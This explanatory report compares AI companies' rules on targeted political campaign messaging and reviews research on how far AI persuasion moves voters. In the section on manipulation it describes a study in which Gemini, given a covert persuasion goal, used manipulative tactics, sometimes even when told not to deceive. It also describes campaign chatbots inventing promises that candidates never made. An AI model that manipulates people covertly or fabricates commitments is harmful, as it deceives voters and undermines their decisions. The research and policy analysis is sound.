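# Should AI chatbots write targeted political persuasion?

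## What AI companies allow campaigns to do

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write political advocacy on request. A campaign worker can type "write a message persuading suburban women in their 40s to vote for this candidate", get a usable draft within seconds, then ask for another version aimed at retired men or first-time voters. AI companies disagree about whether to allow this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules on it since 2023.

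The request is a case of targeted political persuasion, meaning political advocacy written or adapted for a particular group of voters or a particular person. Campaigns did this long before AI, for example by posting leaflets about pensions to streets where many retired people live. In microtargeting, a campaign uses data such as age, address or past donations to choose or write a message for each small group or individual. The request about suburban women needs no data on any one woman. Giving the chatbot a list of named voters and asking for a different letter to each would be microtargeting, and some of the companies' rules treat the two requests differently.

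An AI company's usage policy sets the contract terms for what customers may do with its AI. The company enforces these terms with warnings and account bans. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the Spec from the usage policies, which cover how people use ChatGPT and the API (the interface through which other firms build OpenAI's models into their own software). A campaign can therefore lose its account for requesting an email that ChatGPT wrote without objection. The model's behavior can also differ from the Spec, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and training may not have caught up.

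The rules in dispute here concern users who openly want one-sided material to send to somebody else. They are separate from commitments to a chatbot's own political neutrality, which protect the user. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to nudge the person it is talking to, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth.

### OpenAI's usage policy

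OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, and its examples covered the opening request almost exactly. The policy barred customers from generating campaign material in high volumes, generating campaign material personalized to or targeted at specific demographics, and building chatbots that engaged in political advocacy.

In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections in many large democracies, OpenAI (2024) restated the ban as a rule against building applications for campaigning and lobbying. The company said it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" and would keep the ban until it knew more. That reasoning implies that the ban was provisional, and that evidence that tailored AI messages have little effect would have weakened the case for it. OpenAI also barred chatbots that pretend to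 be candidates or local governments, and applications that discourage people from voting.

By 2026 OpenAI was giving a different reason for its limits. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help article for its customers, says they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This is a claim about how ready society is, so measuring how persuasive the messages are would not settle it.

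The article defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", meaning written, audio or visual material that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages count as scaled. It tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messaging at scale, or that automates its distribution. The restriction applies to every user, including volunteers with private accounts and official campaign staff.

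The forbidden uses include creating campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls, posts, comments and personalized ads. Users may not make individualized or segmented messages for distribution "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". They also may not use the tools to decide which voter, donor or audience should receive which message, so a campaign that wrote ten letters by hand could not ask ChatGPT to match them to voters. The rules also forbid public-facing campaign chatbots, fake endorsements and fake letters from voters.

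Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, event logistics, compliance work, summaries of polling and research, and brainstorming slogans. It may also help a person draft a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver. Much depends in practice on how the words reach the voter. A candidate can have ChatGPT help with a speech to a hall full of suburban women in their 40s, but the campaign cannot have it turn the same paragraphs into an email to them. A doorstep script for canvassers who will visit only women in that age group is both a script that a person delivers and a segmented campaign message, and OpenAI's examples do not settle whether ChatGPT may help write it.

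On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI repeated the ban in an update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and specified that it covers images and video. In the original post, from earlier in the year, OpenAI had tied the ban to a period in which the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies are still developing norms for AI in politics. The update also continued a separate ban on political ads on OpenAI's own platform, which governs what advertisers may show ChatGPT's users and doesn't affect what a campaign writes with the tool. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription this cycle, though using a subscription for memos and speeches breaks no rule.

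### The Model Spec and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. The February 2025 version placed its rule on political persuasion in "Stay in bounds", the chapter that contains the hard rules on concrete safety risks. The rule allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a particular individual or demographic group "for manipulative purposes". It also prohibited tailored content aimed at manipulating the political views of particular people or groups. In August 2025, OpenAI clarified that persuasive content for a broad audience is acceptable even when it concerns a named politician, so a user can ask for an essay on why voters should re-elect a given senator.

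The 2025 wording suggests that this rule bars only manipulative demographic tailoring, not all of it. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. A message that tells suburban women in their 40s about the candidate's actual record on school funding uses a fact about the group to pick reasons its members may care about. One that frightens them with invented figures on child abductions is manipulative, and the rule plainly covers it. But the August clarification expressly permits only content for a broad audience. It doesn't expressly permit honest content for a narrow one, so a cautious model could refuse the opening request and still comply with the document. OpenAI keeps revising the Spec, so this reading applies only to the 2025 text.

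On that reading, the usage policy is stricter than the Spec. The letter about school funding would satisfy the Spec, but sending it to a segment of the voter list would still breach OpenAI's terms. The gap has a practical reason. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely has information about what will happen to its output afterwards. It can check a draft for lies or an appeal to panic, but it usually can't detect whether the draft is one of thousands, so the company has to enforce any limit on scale through its contract and by monitoring accounts.

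A third OpenAI document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires as those risks rise. The first version, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would handle that risk through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

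Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. In January 2024, OpenAI had justified its campaign ban by citing its uncertainty about personalized persuasion. Fifteen months later, it dropped persuasion from the framework it used to measure such abilities before release, which seems inconsistent with that reason. The decision has some merit, because harm from political persuasion depends heavily on who sends what to whom, and usage rules address that more directly than a laboratory test of the model does. But it leaves OpenAI more reliant on its usage policy to prevent that harm.

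### Anthropic's three positions

Anthropic's early rules were similar. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (February 2024), the company said it was being cautious because generative AI was relatively new. It banned campaigning and lobbying, chatbots that pretended to be a candidate, and the use of Claude for "targeted political campaigns".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June 2024, covered more than the word "campaigning" suggests. It forbade customers to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also banned soliciting votes, donations or public support for a political entity, and lobbying officials. Read literally, it even barred a tenant from getting help with a letter to the newspaper in favor of a rent cap. The ban applied regardless of audience, so it covered both the request about suburban women and a request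 for a general campaign leaflet.

Anthropic gave up this position in August 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) defended the old ban as appropriate given the unknown risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes, and said those risks remained prominent. But users had reported that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 the company prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting". It said it wanted to stop activity that is "misleading or invasive". "Invasive" presumably describes targeting, since "misleading" already covers deception. This suggests that Anthropic was at least as worried about the use of people's data as about the effectiveness of tailored messages.

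Whether the targeting rule covered the opening request depends on its exact wording. The rule barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as quoted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). It clearly forbade writing a different letter to each named voter from a file on that voter. It probably didn't forbid one message for all suburban women in their 40s, because such a message draws on no individual's profile, although Anthropic's looser phrase about voter targeting could have covered it.

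By April 2026, Anthropic expected Claude to help with ordinary campaign writing, which its rules had prohibited two years earlier. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as "creating campaign content". The test counted a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

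Anthropic announced a third position, in a further rewrite of its policy, on 8 October 2026, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. The policy no longer bans personalized targeting, as Rijo reported that day, and the prohibitions that apply to all users include no equivalent.

The reasons Anthropic gave center on deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already prohibited this, in rules spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic combined those rules into a new section that covers all deceptive activity, political or commercial. It presented the changes to the elections section as a refocusing, the latest of the refinements it has made to its political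 rules with each version of the policy. Anthropic says most of the update clarifies existing rules, but removing the ban on targeting permits something the old policy prohibited.

What remains is a set of conditions on how a campaign behaves. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* customers may not:

- spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting procedures
- pose as a real candidate, election authority, campaign or news outlet
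- conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion
- send voters automated calls or messages at scale that hide their artificial origin
- suppress turnout through deception or intimidation

The two companies have moved apart on the fourth condition. OpenAI forbids automated campaign texts altogether, while Anthropic forbids them when the sender conceals that a machine produced them.

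Other parts of the policy still set some limits on tailoring. Anthropic prohibits customers from gathering private information without permission, tracking a person's online activities without consent, and using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions. It also prohibits products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decision-making, which is close to OpenAI's test in the Model Spec. None of these clauses would obviously stop a campaign from giving Claude its own list of past donors and asking for an honest letter suited to each. A campaign that scraped voters' social media accounts to build the list would be more likely to break the rules. Anthropic may now warn or suspend a customer it merely suspects of a violation, whereas the 2025 text required it to have learned of one.

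### Google, Meta and the Munich accord

Other large companies have mostly regulated the places where political content appears. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answers, and in 2024 it extended the limits to more countries. Users who asked Gemini about a candidate typically got a suggestion to try Google Search. This rule concerns information for voters and restricts campaign writing only incidentally, when a request mentions an election or a candidate. Since November 2023 Google has also required election advertisers to disclose synthetic images, video or audio that realistically depict people or events. That requirement does not cover ad text written by a chatbot.

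Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in November 2023 that political advertisers could not use its generative AI advertising tools, which produce backgrounds and variations of ad text. The company applied the same restriction to ads for housing, jobs, credit and several other regulated subjects. The restriction did not stop a campaign from writing twenty versions of an ad with another company's chatbot and running them on Facebook.

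The industry's one joint commitment is narrower still. At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting and labeling AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The accord does not cover written text or honest advocacy, whether tailored or not.

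### The opening request under each rule

The table shows how each rule applies to the message for suburban women in their 40s and to the microtargeted version, in which the campaign supplies data on named voters and wants a separate message for each. The entries are for truthful messages that the campaign signs.

| Rule | One message for the group | A separate message for each named voter |
|---|---|---|
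| OpenAI usage policy, March 2023 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI usage policy, 2026 | Forbidden as an email, text or ad; unclear as a script that a person delivers | Forbidden |
| OpenAI Model Spec, 2025 wording | Not barred unless manipulative, though not expressly permitted | The same |
| Anthropic usage policy, June 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic usage policy, September 2025 | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
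| Anthropic usage policy, November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed, if the campaign obtained the data properly and automated messages do not hide their artificial origin |
| Google's disclosure rule for election ads, 2023 | No label needed for text | No label needed for text |
| Meta's rule on its AI ad tools, 2023 | Forbidden with Meta's tools; no bar on text written elsewhere | The same |
| Munich accord, 2024 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

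## The arguments for refusing and for allowing it

OpenAI's ban on tailored campaign email and Anthropic's decision to allow it both have supporters outside the two companies. Some election and privacy groups want AI companies to refuse requests for tailored messages. Campaign consultants and firms that sell AI tools to candidates want companies to allow such messages, as do free-speech advocates who distrust corporate limits on political writing.

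The most direct request for refusal came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington. Its *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024) urged companies to prohibit "political campaign activities or demographic targeting", at least in the short term, and to develop transparent goals for the longer term. Without such goals, a company can keep a temporary ban indefinitely. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on voting rights, has published less categorical advice. Its *Generative AI in Political Advertising* (Tucker, 2023) told campaigns to watch for both the risks and the opportunities of using AI to reach voters.

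### Cost and volume

If a personal letter takes fifteen minutes to write, letters to 10,000 voters take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A chatbot can draft them all in an afternoon for very little money. Supporters of a ban think the work required usefully limited how much persuasion a campaign could produce, and they expect voters to receive far more of it once that limit is gone.

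AI can make writing cheaper, but campaigns still have to pay for postage, text messages and advertising space. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections, partly because target audiences are hard to reach. The worry about volume is therefore strongest for email and social media comments, which cost almost nothing to send or post.

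Some people in the campaign business value AI more for answering voters than for sending extra messages. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach*, says AI's real power is in "increasing your capacity to respond". A campaign with four staff members can't answer 3,000 emailed questions about school funding, but it could check and send 3,000 replies drafted by AI. Voters who wrote in have asked to hear from the campaign, so the complaint about unwanted volume hardly applies. OpenAI's ban on individualized messages would probably cover these replies too.

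### Different messages for different voters

Critics of microtargeting fear that voters will form incompatible pictures of the same candidate and that nobody will be able to correct them. For example, a candidate could promise retired people higher pensions and promise young workers a cut in the payroll tax that funds those pensions. If she did this on television, opponents and reporters would see both promises and ask how they fit together. If she used private texts and emails, the people who received one promise might never see the other.

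Campaign professionals reply that adapting a message to its audience is ordinary politics, both in direct mail and in door-to-door canvassing. A canvasser talks about bus routes on a street where few people own cars, and about parking on a street where many do.

That precedent justifies choosing which true things to mention, but not making incompatible promises, which were just as dishonest in direct mail and are harder to catch with AI. A reporter could once collect all twelve versions of a leaflet by asking readers to send them in. Nobody can collect 50,000 different letters that way. If campaigns had to file copies in a public archive, reporters could use a chatbot to search it for contradictions, and tailoring wouldn't have to be banned. But no AI company can create a complete archive alone, because campaigns write with one firm's model and send through another firm's service. Until an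 archive exists, a company has a reason to refuse individual tailoring even if every letter is accurate.

### Promises the candidate never made

On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterms, Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters could receive false information or "promises the campaign may not actually endorse". A language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not the candidate has a position. If a voter asks a candidate's chatbot whether she will keep the county hospital open, it may say yes because the rest of her platform supports hospitals. The voter then has what looks like a written commitment, and the candidate may never learn of it.

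Firms that build these chatbots try to restrict the material their models use. Convos trains its models entirely on material such as the candidate's website, according to Deseret News (2026). This makes a chatbot less likely to invent a position for the candidate, but it can still do so by misreading the material. Human canvassers also make promises they shouldn't, but each speaks to a few dozen voters a day, while a faulty chatbot can repeat the same error to thousands.

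The risk of unapproved promises is smaller when AI only writes drafts, because staff can read an email before it goes out to 40,000 women. The problem returns when a campaign moves from one message per group to one per voter, since staff can't read 40,000 different emails. This is a good reason for a company to treat requests for group messages differently from requests for individual ones, as Anthropic did in 2025.

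People who have studied campaign chatbots disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. In Tech Policy Press' *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role*, Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said he "very much" did not see them as a positive use. Nathan Sanders, who writes about AI and democracy, thought the technology wasn't yet good enough but expected it could eventually give useful information to voters who want it, especially in local races. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells such bots, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that he wants to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". The same bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use those records to shape later messages.

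In *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, Schneier describes a larger possible benefit. Many voters adopt policy positions out of party loyalty, and talking those positions through can change them and even reduce polarization. Schneier thinks language models are well suited to these conversations because informed, even-tempered people to talk with are hard to find. A campaign's own bot is poorly suited to them, though, because the campaign built it to win votes.

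### Money, languages and small campaigns

Early in 2024, some enthusiasts predicted that AI would help campaigns that couldn't afford consultants compete with those that could, according to the Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*. The prediction is reasonable for writing. A school board candidate with no staff can get a competent draft she couldn't have paid for, while a Senate campaign that already has writers gets its drafts faster. In Marketplace's *How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that campaigns have so far used the technology to work faster, not to persuade voters. Campaigns with few people benefit most from the time saved.

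Critics answer that when everyone can write cheaply, the richest campaigns gain most, because data and delivery still cost money. A wealthy campaign can send a different text to each of a million voters, while a school board candidate may have only 300 email addresses. Both effects can occur in the same election, and which is larger probably depends on the office, since a local race needs less data and advertising than a Senate race.

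A ban doesn't restore the earlier balance either. Wealthy campaigns can hire writers, or engineers to set up an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run outside its maker's control), but a volunteer campaign that relies on an ordinary ChatGPT subscription often can't.

Cheap translation also helps voters who speak other languages, whom a small campaign might otherwise skip. A city council candidate can use a chatbot to translate her leaflet into Vietnamese or Tagalog within minutes. She still needs a speaker of the language to check the result, but checking costs less than translating. OpenAI's restrictions seem to forbid a translated campaign email, because its recipients are a segment of the voter list.

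### Companies and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress, the states and other public bodies from abridging freedom of speech, but it leaves private companies free to set their own terms. A law against AI-written campaign letters would face a constitutional challenge, while OpenAI's own rule against them is lawful for the same reason that a newspaper may turn away a political ad. The free-speech objection to a company's rule is therefore an argument about good practice.

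The argument against refusing has some force in practice. A candidate turned away by one newspaper can try another, but only a few companies make the most capable chatbots, and a shared rule among them would affect campaigns across the country. Their unelected executives would decide which political speech gets cheap help. The companies also have their own interests in some votes. In a referendum on AI regulation, a ban on campaign messaging would formally apply to both sides equally, but any lapse in enforcement would look self-serving.

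Vague rules make lapses more likely. OpenAI gives no number for what counts as "scaled", so two volunteers who ask for the same ten emails may get different treatment. Users can't easily tell whether such a difference is random or the result of political bias. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, and two other organizations on a broader review of how its models handle freedom of expression.

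Narrow rules also leave companies with discretion. To enforce a rule against misleading political information, a company has to decide which political claims are misleading. With a ban on all campaign email, it only has to decide whether something is campaign email. People who fear corporate power over speech may therefore have reason to prefer the broader ban in some cases, provided the company defines its terms.

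### Persuasion and manipulation

Privacy groups also object that campaigns can use what they know about people against them. A campaign with a file showing that a man has fallen behind on his rent can see which housing policies might help him, but also where he is vulnerable.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, try to separate these two uses. They define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Their analysis covers AI-written campaign text that a person sends word for word.

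They also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation harms people in the process by undermining their ability to decide for themselves, even if they vote as they would have anyway. Rational persuasion doesn't harm people in this way, but it can still lead them to a bad decision when important facts are missing.

On this account, tailoring is mostly harmless. El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms of AI persuasion by the risk that the process of persuasion itself does harm, with deception and manipulative strategies at the top and personalization at the bottom. They suggest that someone promoting train travel might mention its speed to a person in a hurry and its lower emissions to a person who worries about the climate. Both reasons are true, and each listener can weigh the one that matters to them. Personalization becomes dangerous when it makes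 another mechanism more effective, for example when a campaign finds anxious people and sends them frightening messages. The ranking is a judgment about priorities, and El-Sayed and colleagues call it inexact.

Suppose that a campaign for the state legislature wants to send suburban women in their 40s one of these messages:

- The candidate voted to keep every elementary school in the county open until 6 p.m. for after-school care.
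- A stranger could be watching your daughter walk home, and the candidate's opponent voted against extra police patrols.
- The candidate's opponent voted to close the county's maternity ward. (In fact she voted to keep it open.)

The message about after-school care is rational persuasion because it gives a true and relevant reason to women who are likely to have children at school. It is also one-sided. If the same vote raised property taxes, leaving that out would come close to what El-Sayed and colleagues call cherry-picking, which they list under a mechanism of intermediate risk. A company that strictly prohibited such omissions would reject nearly every campaign leaflet.

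The message about the daughter is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering, which means exaggerating or inventing dangers, as a manipulative strategy, but they accept that sound reasoning can include relevant emotions. A warning may be fair if attacks near local schools have risen. It is manipulative if such attacks are extremely rare in the county and the campaign chose the subject only because a poll showed that these women fear it. The model needs local crime figures to judge the message. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes traditional political messaging as heavily reliant on appeals to emotions such as fear and anger. A chatbot that refused all such appeals would therefore refuse much of what campaigns already send.

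The maternity ward message is deceptive, and it would be wrong even if the campaign sent it to everyone. Tailoring makes it worse by directing the lie at people it is likely to alarm. A model may miss the lie because the message reads like the honest one about after-school care, and only the voting record shows that it is false. AEI also notes that in recent studies chatbots persuaded people with dense factual claims whether or not the claims were accurate, so a dishonest campaign doesn't need to sound emotional.

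DeepMind later measured how often a chatbot manipulates people and whether the manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards. Others discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and told the other not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other.

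Both versions moved people on public policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, but the model may have used fear when people were already resisting. Still, the results suggest that a campaign loses little persuasive power by staying honest. The 8.8% figure is less reassuring, because it means that a model told to persuade someone will sometimes manipulate them without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues did not test AI as a tool for writing campaign material, where a staff member could delete manipulative sentences.

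These distinctions support a middle view between a ban and free use, in which tailoring is acceptable but deception and hidden authorship are wrong. Anthropic now takes roughly this position in its usage policy. Rijo, discussing the policy's effect on marketing and media firms, concludes that it "says more about deception and less about specific business models". The middle view handles the maternity ward message well, but it works less well for the candidate who makes incompatible promises on pensions and payroll tax, because a reviewer who sees one letter at a time would find nothing false in either.

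### What voters worry about

In a poll by the Rainey Center, a US policy organization, 62% of voters said their main concern about AI in politics was "false or misleading content". Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the result without the sample size or the full question, so readers can't work out the margin of error or see the other answer options. About one voter in five had used, or might use, AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. Of that group, 44% would use it to summarize news or political topics and 43% to check facts.

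The result somewhat supports rules against deception, which OpenAI and Anthropic already have. It gives much less guidance on honest tailoring, because a voter who strongly dislikes campaigns using her personal data could still name false content as her greatest concern.

### Where the sides part

Part of the dispute depends on whether AI persuades people better than the methods campaigns already use. If a chatbot's letter works no better than a consultant's, fears of a uniquely powerful tool are unfounded, though the objections about volume and unapproved promises remain. How much tailoring adds is a separate question. *Don't Panic Yet* cites the limited effectiveness of AI microtargeting as one reason for calm. If tailoring adds little, the arguments for refusing and for allowing it are both weaker, because a ban would prevent little harm and honest campaigns would lose little persuasive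 power, though they would still lose the time savings and the translations.

Experiments can't settle whether tailoring is wrong in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues think it does little harm on its own. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for a ban "at least in the short term", which suggests its objection also depends on circumstances. Someone who believes a candidate owes every voter the same public case will object even to accurate tailored letters.

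The sides also disagree about whether a company's refusal changes anything. Slashdot reported candidates' payments for OpenAI subscriptions, but these don't settle the question because they don't show what the campaigns used ChatGPT for. Most of the people interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* doubted that voluntary guardrails against AI deception would last once such deception was first proven to work. A supporter of refusal can accept this and still argue that a ban makes abuse slower and more expensive, or that a company shouldn't do work it considers harmful just because a competitor will.

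## How far AI messages and tailoring move voters

In experiments, AI-written political messages change people's opinions by a few points, and a conversation with a chatbot usually changes them more. In the largest study, tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point on a 100-point scale. These effects are probably smaller in a real campaign, because most voters ignore political messages.

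In most of the experiments, researchers pay people to take an online survey and ask how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some people to read an AI message or talk to a chatbot, while a comparison group gets nothing persuasive. The percentage-point effect is the gap between the two groups' average agreement afterwards. An effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved from 50 to 55, or that one person in ten moved from 50 to 100, but it doesn't mean that 5% of people changed their vote.

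### Single messages

Language models have been able to write persuasive single messages, such as campaign emails, texts and leaflets, for several years. Goldstein and colleagues found that AI-generated propaganda could be as persuasive as propaganda written by people (cited in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, 2026). In three experiments with 4,829 people, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages written by openly available models changed readers' views, even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

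In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with models from 2024 and early 2025. Some of their UK participants read a 200-word message arguing for a policy. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one by the larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9.

Those figures are much larger than the usual estimates for political advertising. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign ads moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The results are not directly comparable, because it is easier to change someone's view of a policy they have rarely thought about than their choice between two well-known candidates. A campaign that emails an AI-written leaflet about a presidential candidate should probably expect an effect closer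 to that of the ads.

### Conversations

Hackenburg and Tappin's main experiments, run from December 2024 to May 2025, tested conversations. The experiments had 76,977 participants, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading its message did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points.

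By contrast, two smaller studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The larger study is better evidence on this point, since a small one can easily miss a difference of three points.

Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, they had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the candidate the model favored rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The model adapted its arguments to each person's stated political preferences, so this figure combines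 the effect of conversation with any gain from tailoring. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Similar chatbots had larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of roughly 10 points among people who talked to a bot supporting the candidate they liked less. The samples were 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Accounts of the US results by party conflict. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, while 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51. Either way, few Americans changed how they planned to vote. The US effect may have been smaller because almost everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. If so, chatbots might have more influence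 in a school board race, where many voters know nothing about the candidates.

Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more.

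The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A campaign that replaces volunteer texters with a chatbot may gain little persuasive power if the texts stay short.

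In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change what people do by giving each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the comparison group, and the canvassers by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior. But conversations full of facts, which change opinions most, are less effective at getting people to act, so a campaign can't assume that the most convincing chatbot will also be the best at getting its supporters to turn out.

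### The gain from tailoring

The gain from tailoring is how much more a tailored message moves opinion than the best message sent to everyone. Hackenburg and Tappin's team tried three methods of tailoring. They gave the model a person's initial opinion and the person's written reasons for it. They trained models on conversations labeled with people's views, age, gender, party and other details. They trained a second model to pick the reply that should work best on each person. Across the three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than 1 point.

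The same experiments measured other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 |
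| Giving it, or training it on, personal data | 0.4 |

A campaign that wants a more persuasive chatbot would therefore do better to ask for more evidence than to upload its voter file.

The best-known evidence that tailoring does help comes from an older model. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. When GPT-4 didn't have it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

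The evidence for this apparently large gain from tailoring is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the difference between the two versions was barely statistically significant. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, Salvi and colleagues found no reliable advantage even with personal data. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room, it couldn't win by listing many facts, so choosing the right one may have mattered more. If so, tailoring could be more useful in a text message than in a long conversation.

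Studies of single messages also disagree. In 2024 Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant gain from tailoring messages with GPT-4. But in four studies by Matz and colleagues, summarized by *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed messages that weren't personalized. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) suggests that the results differ partly because the large studies with little gain compared tailoring with strong generic prompts, which makes tailoring look less effective than a weak comparison would.

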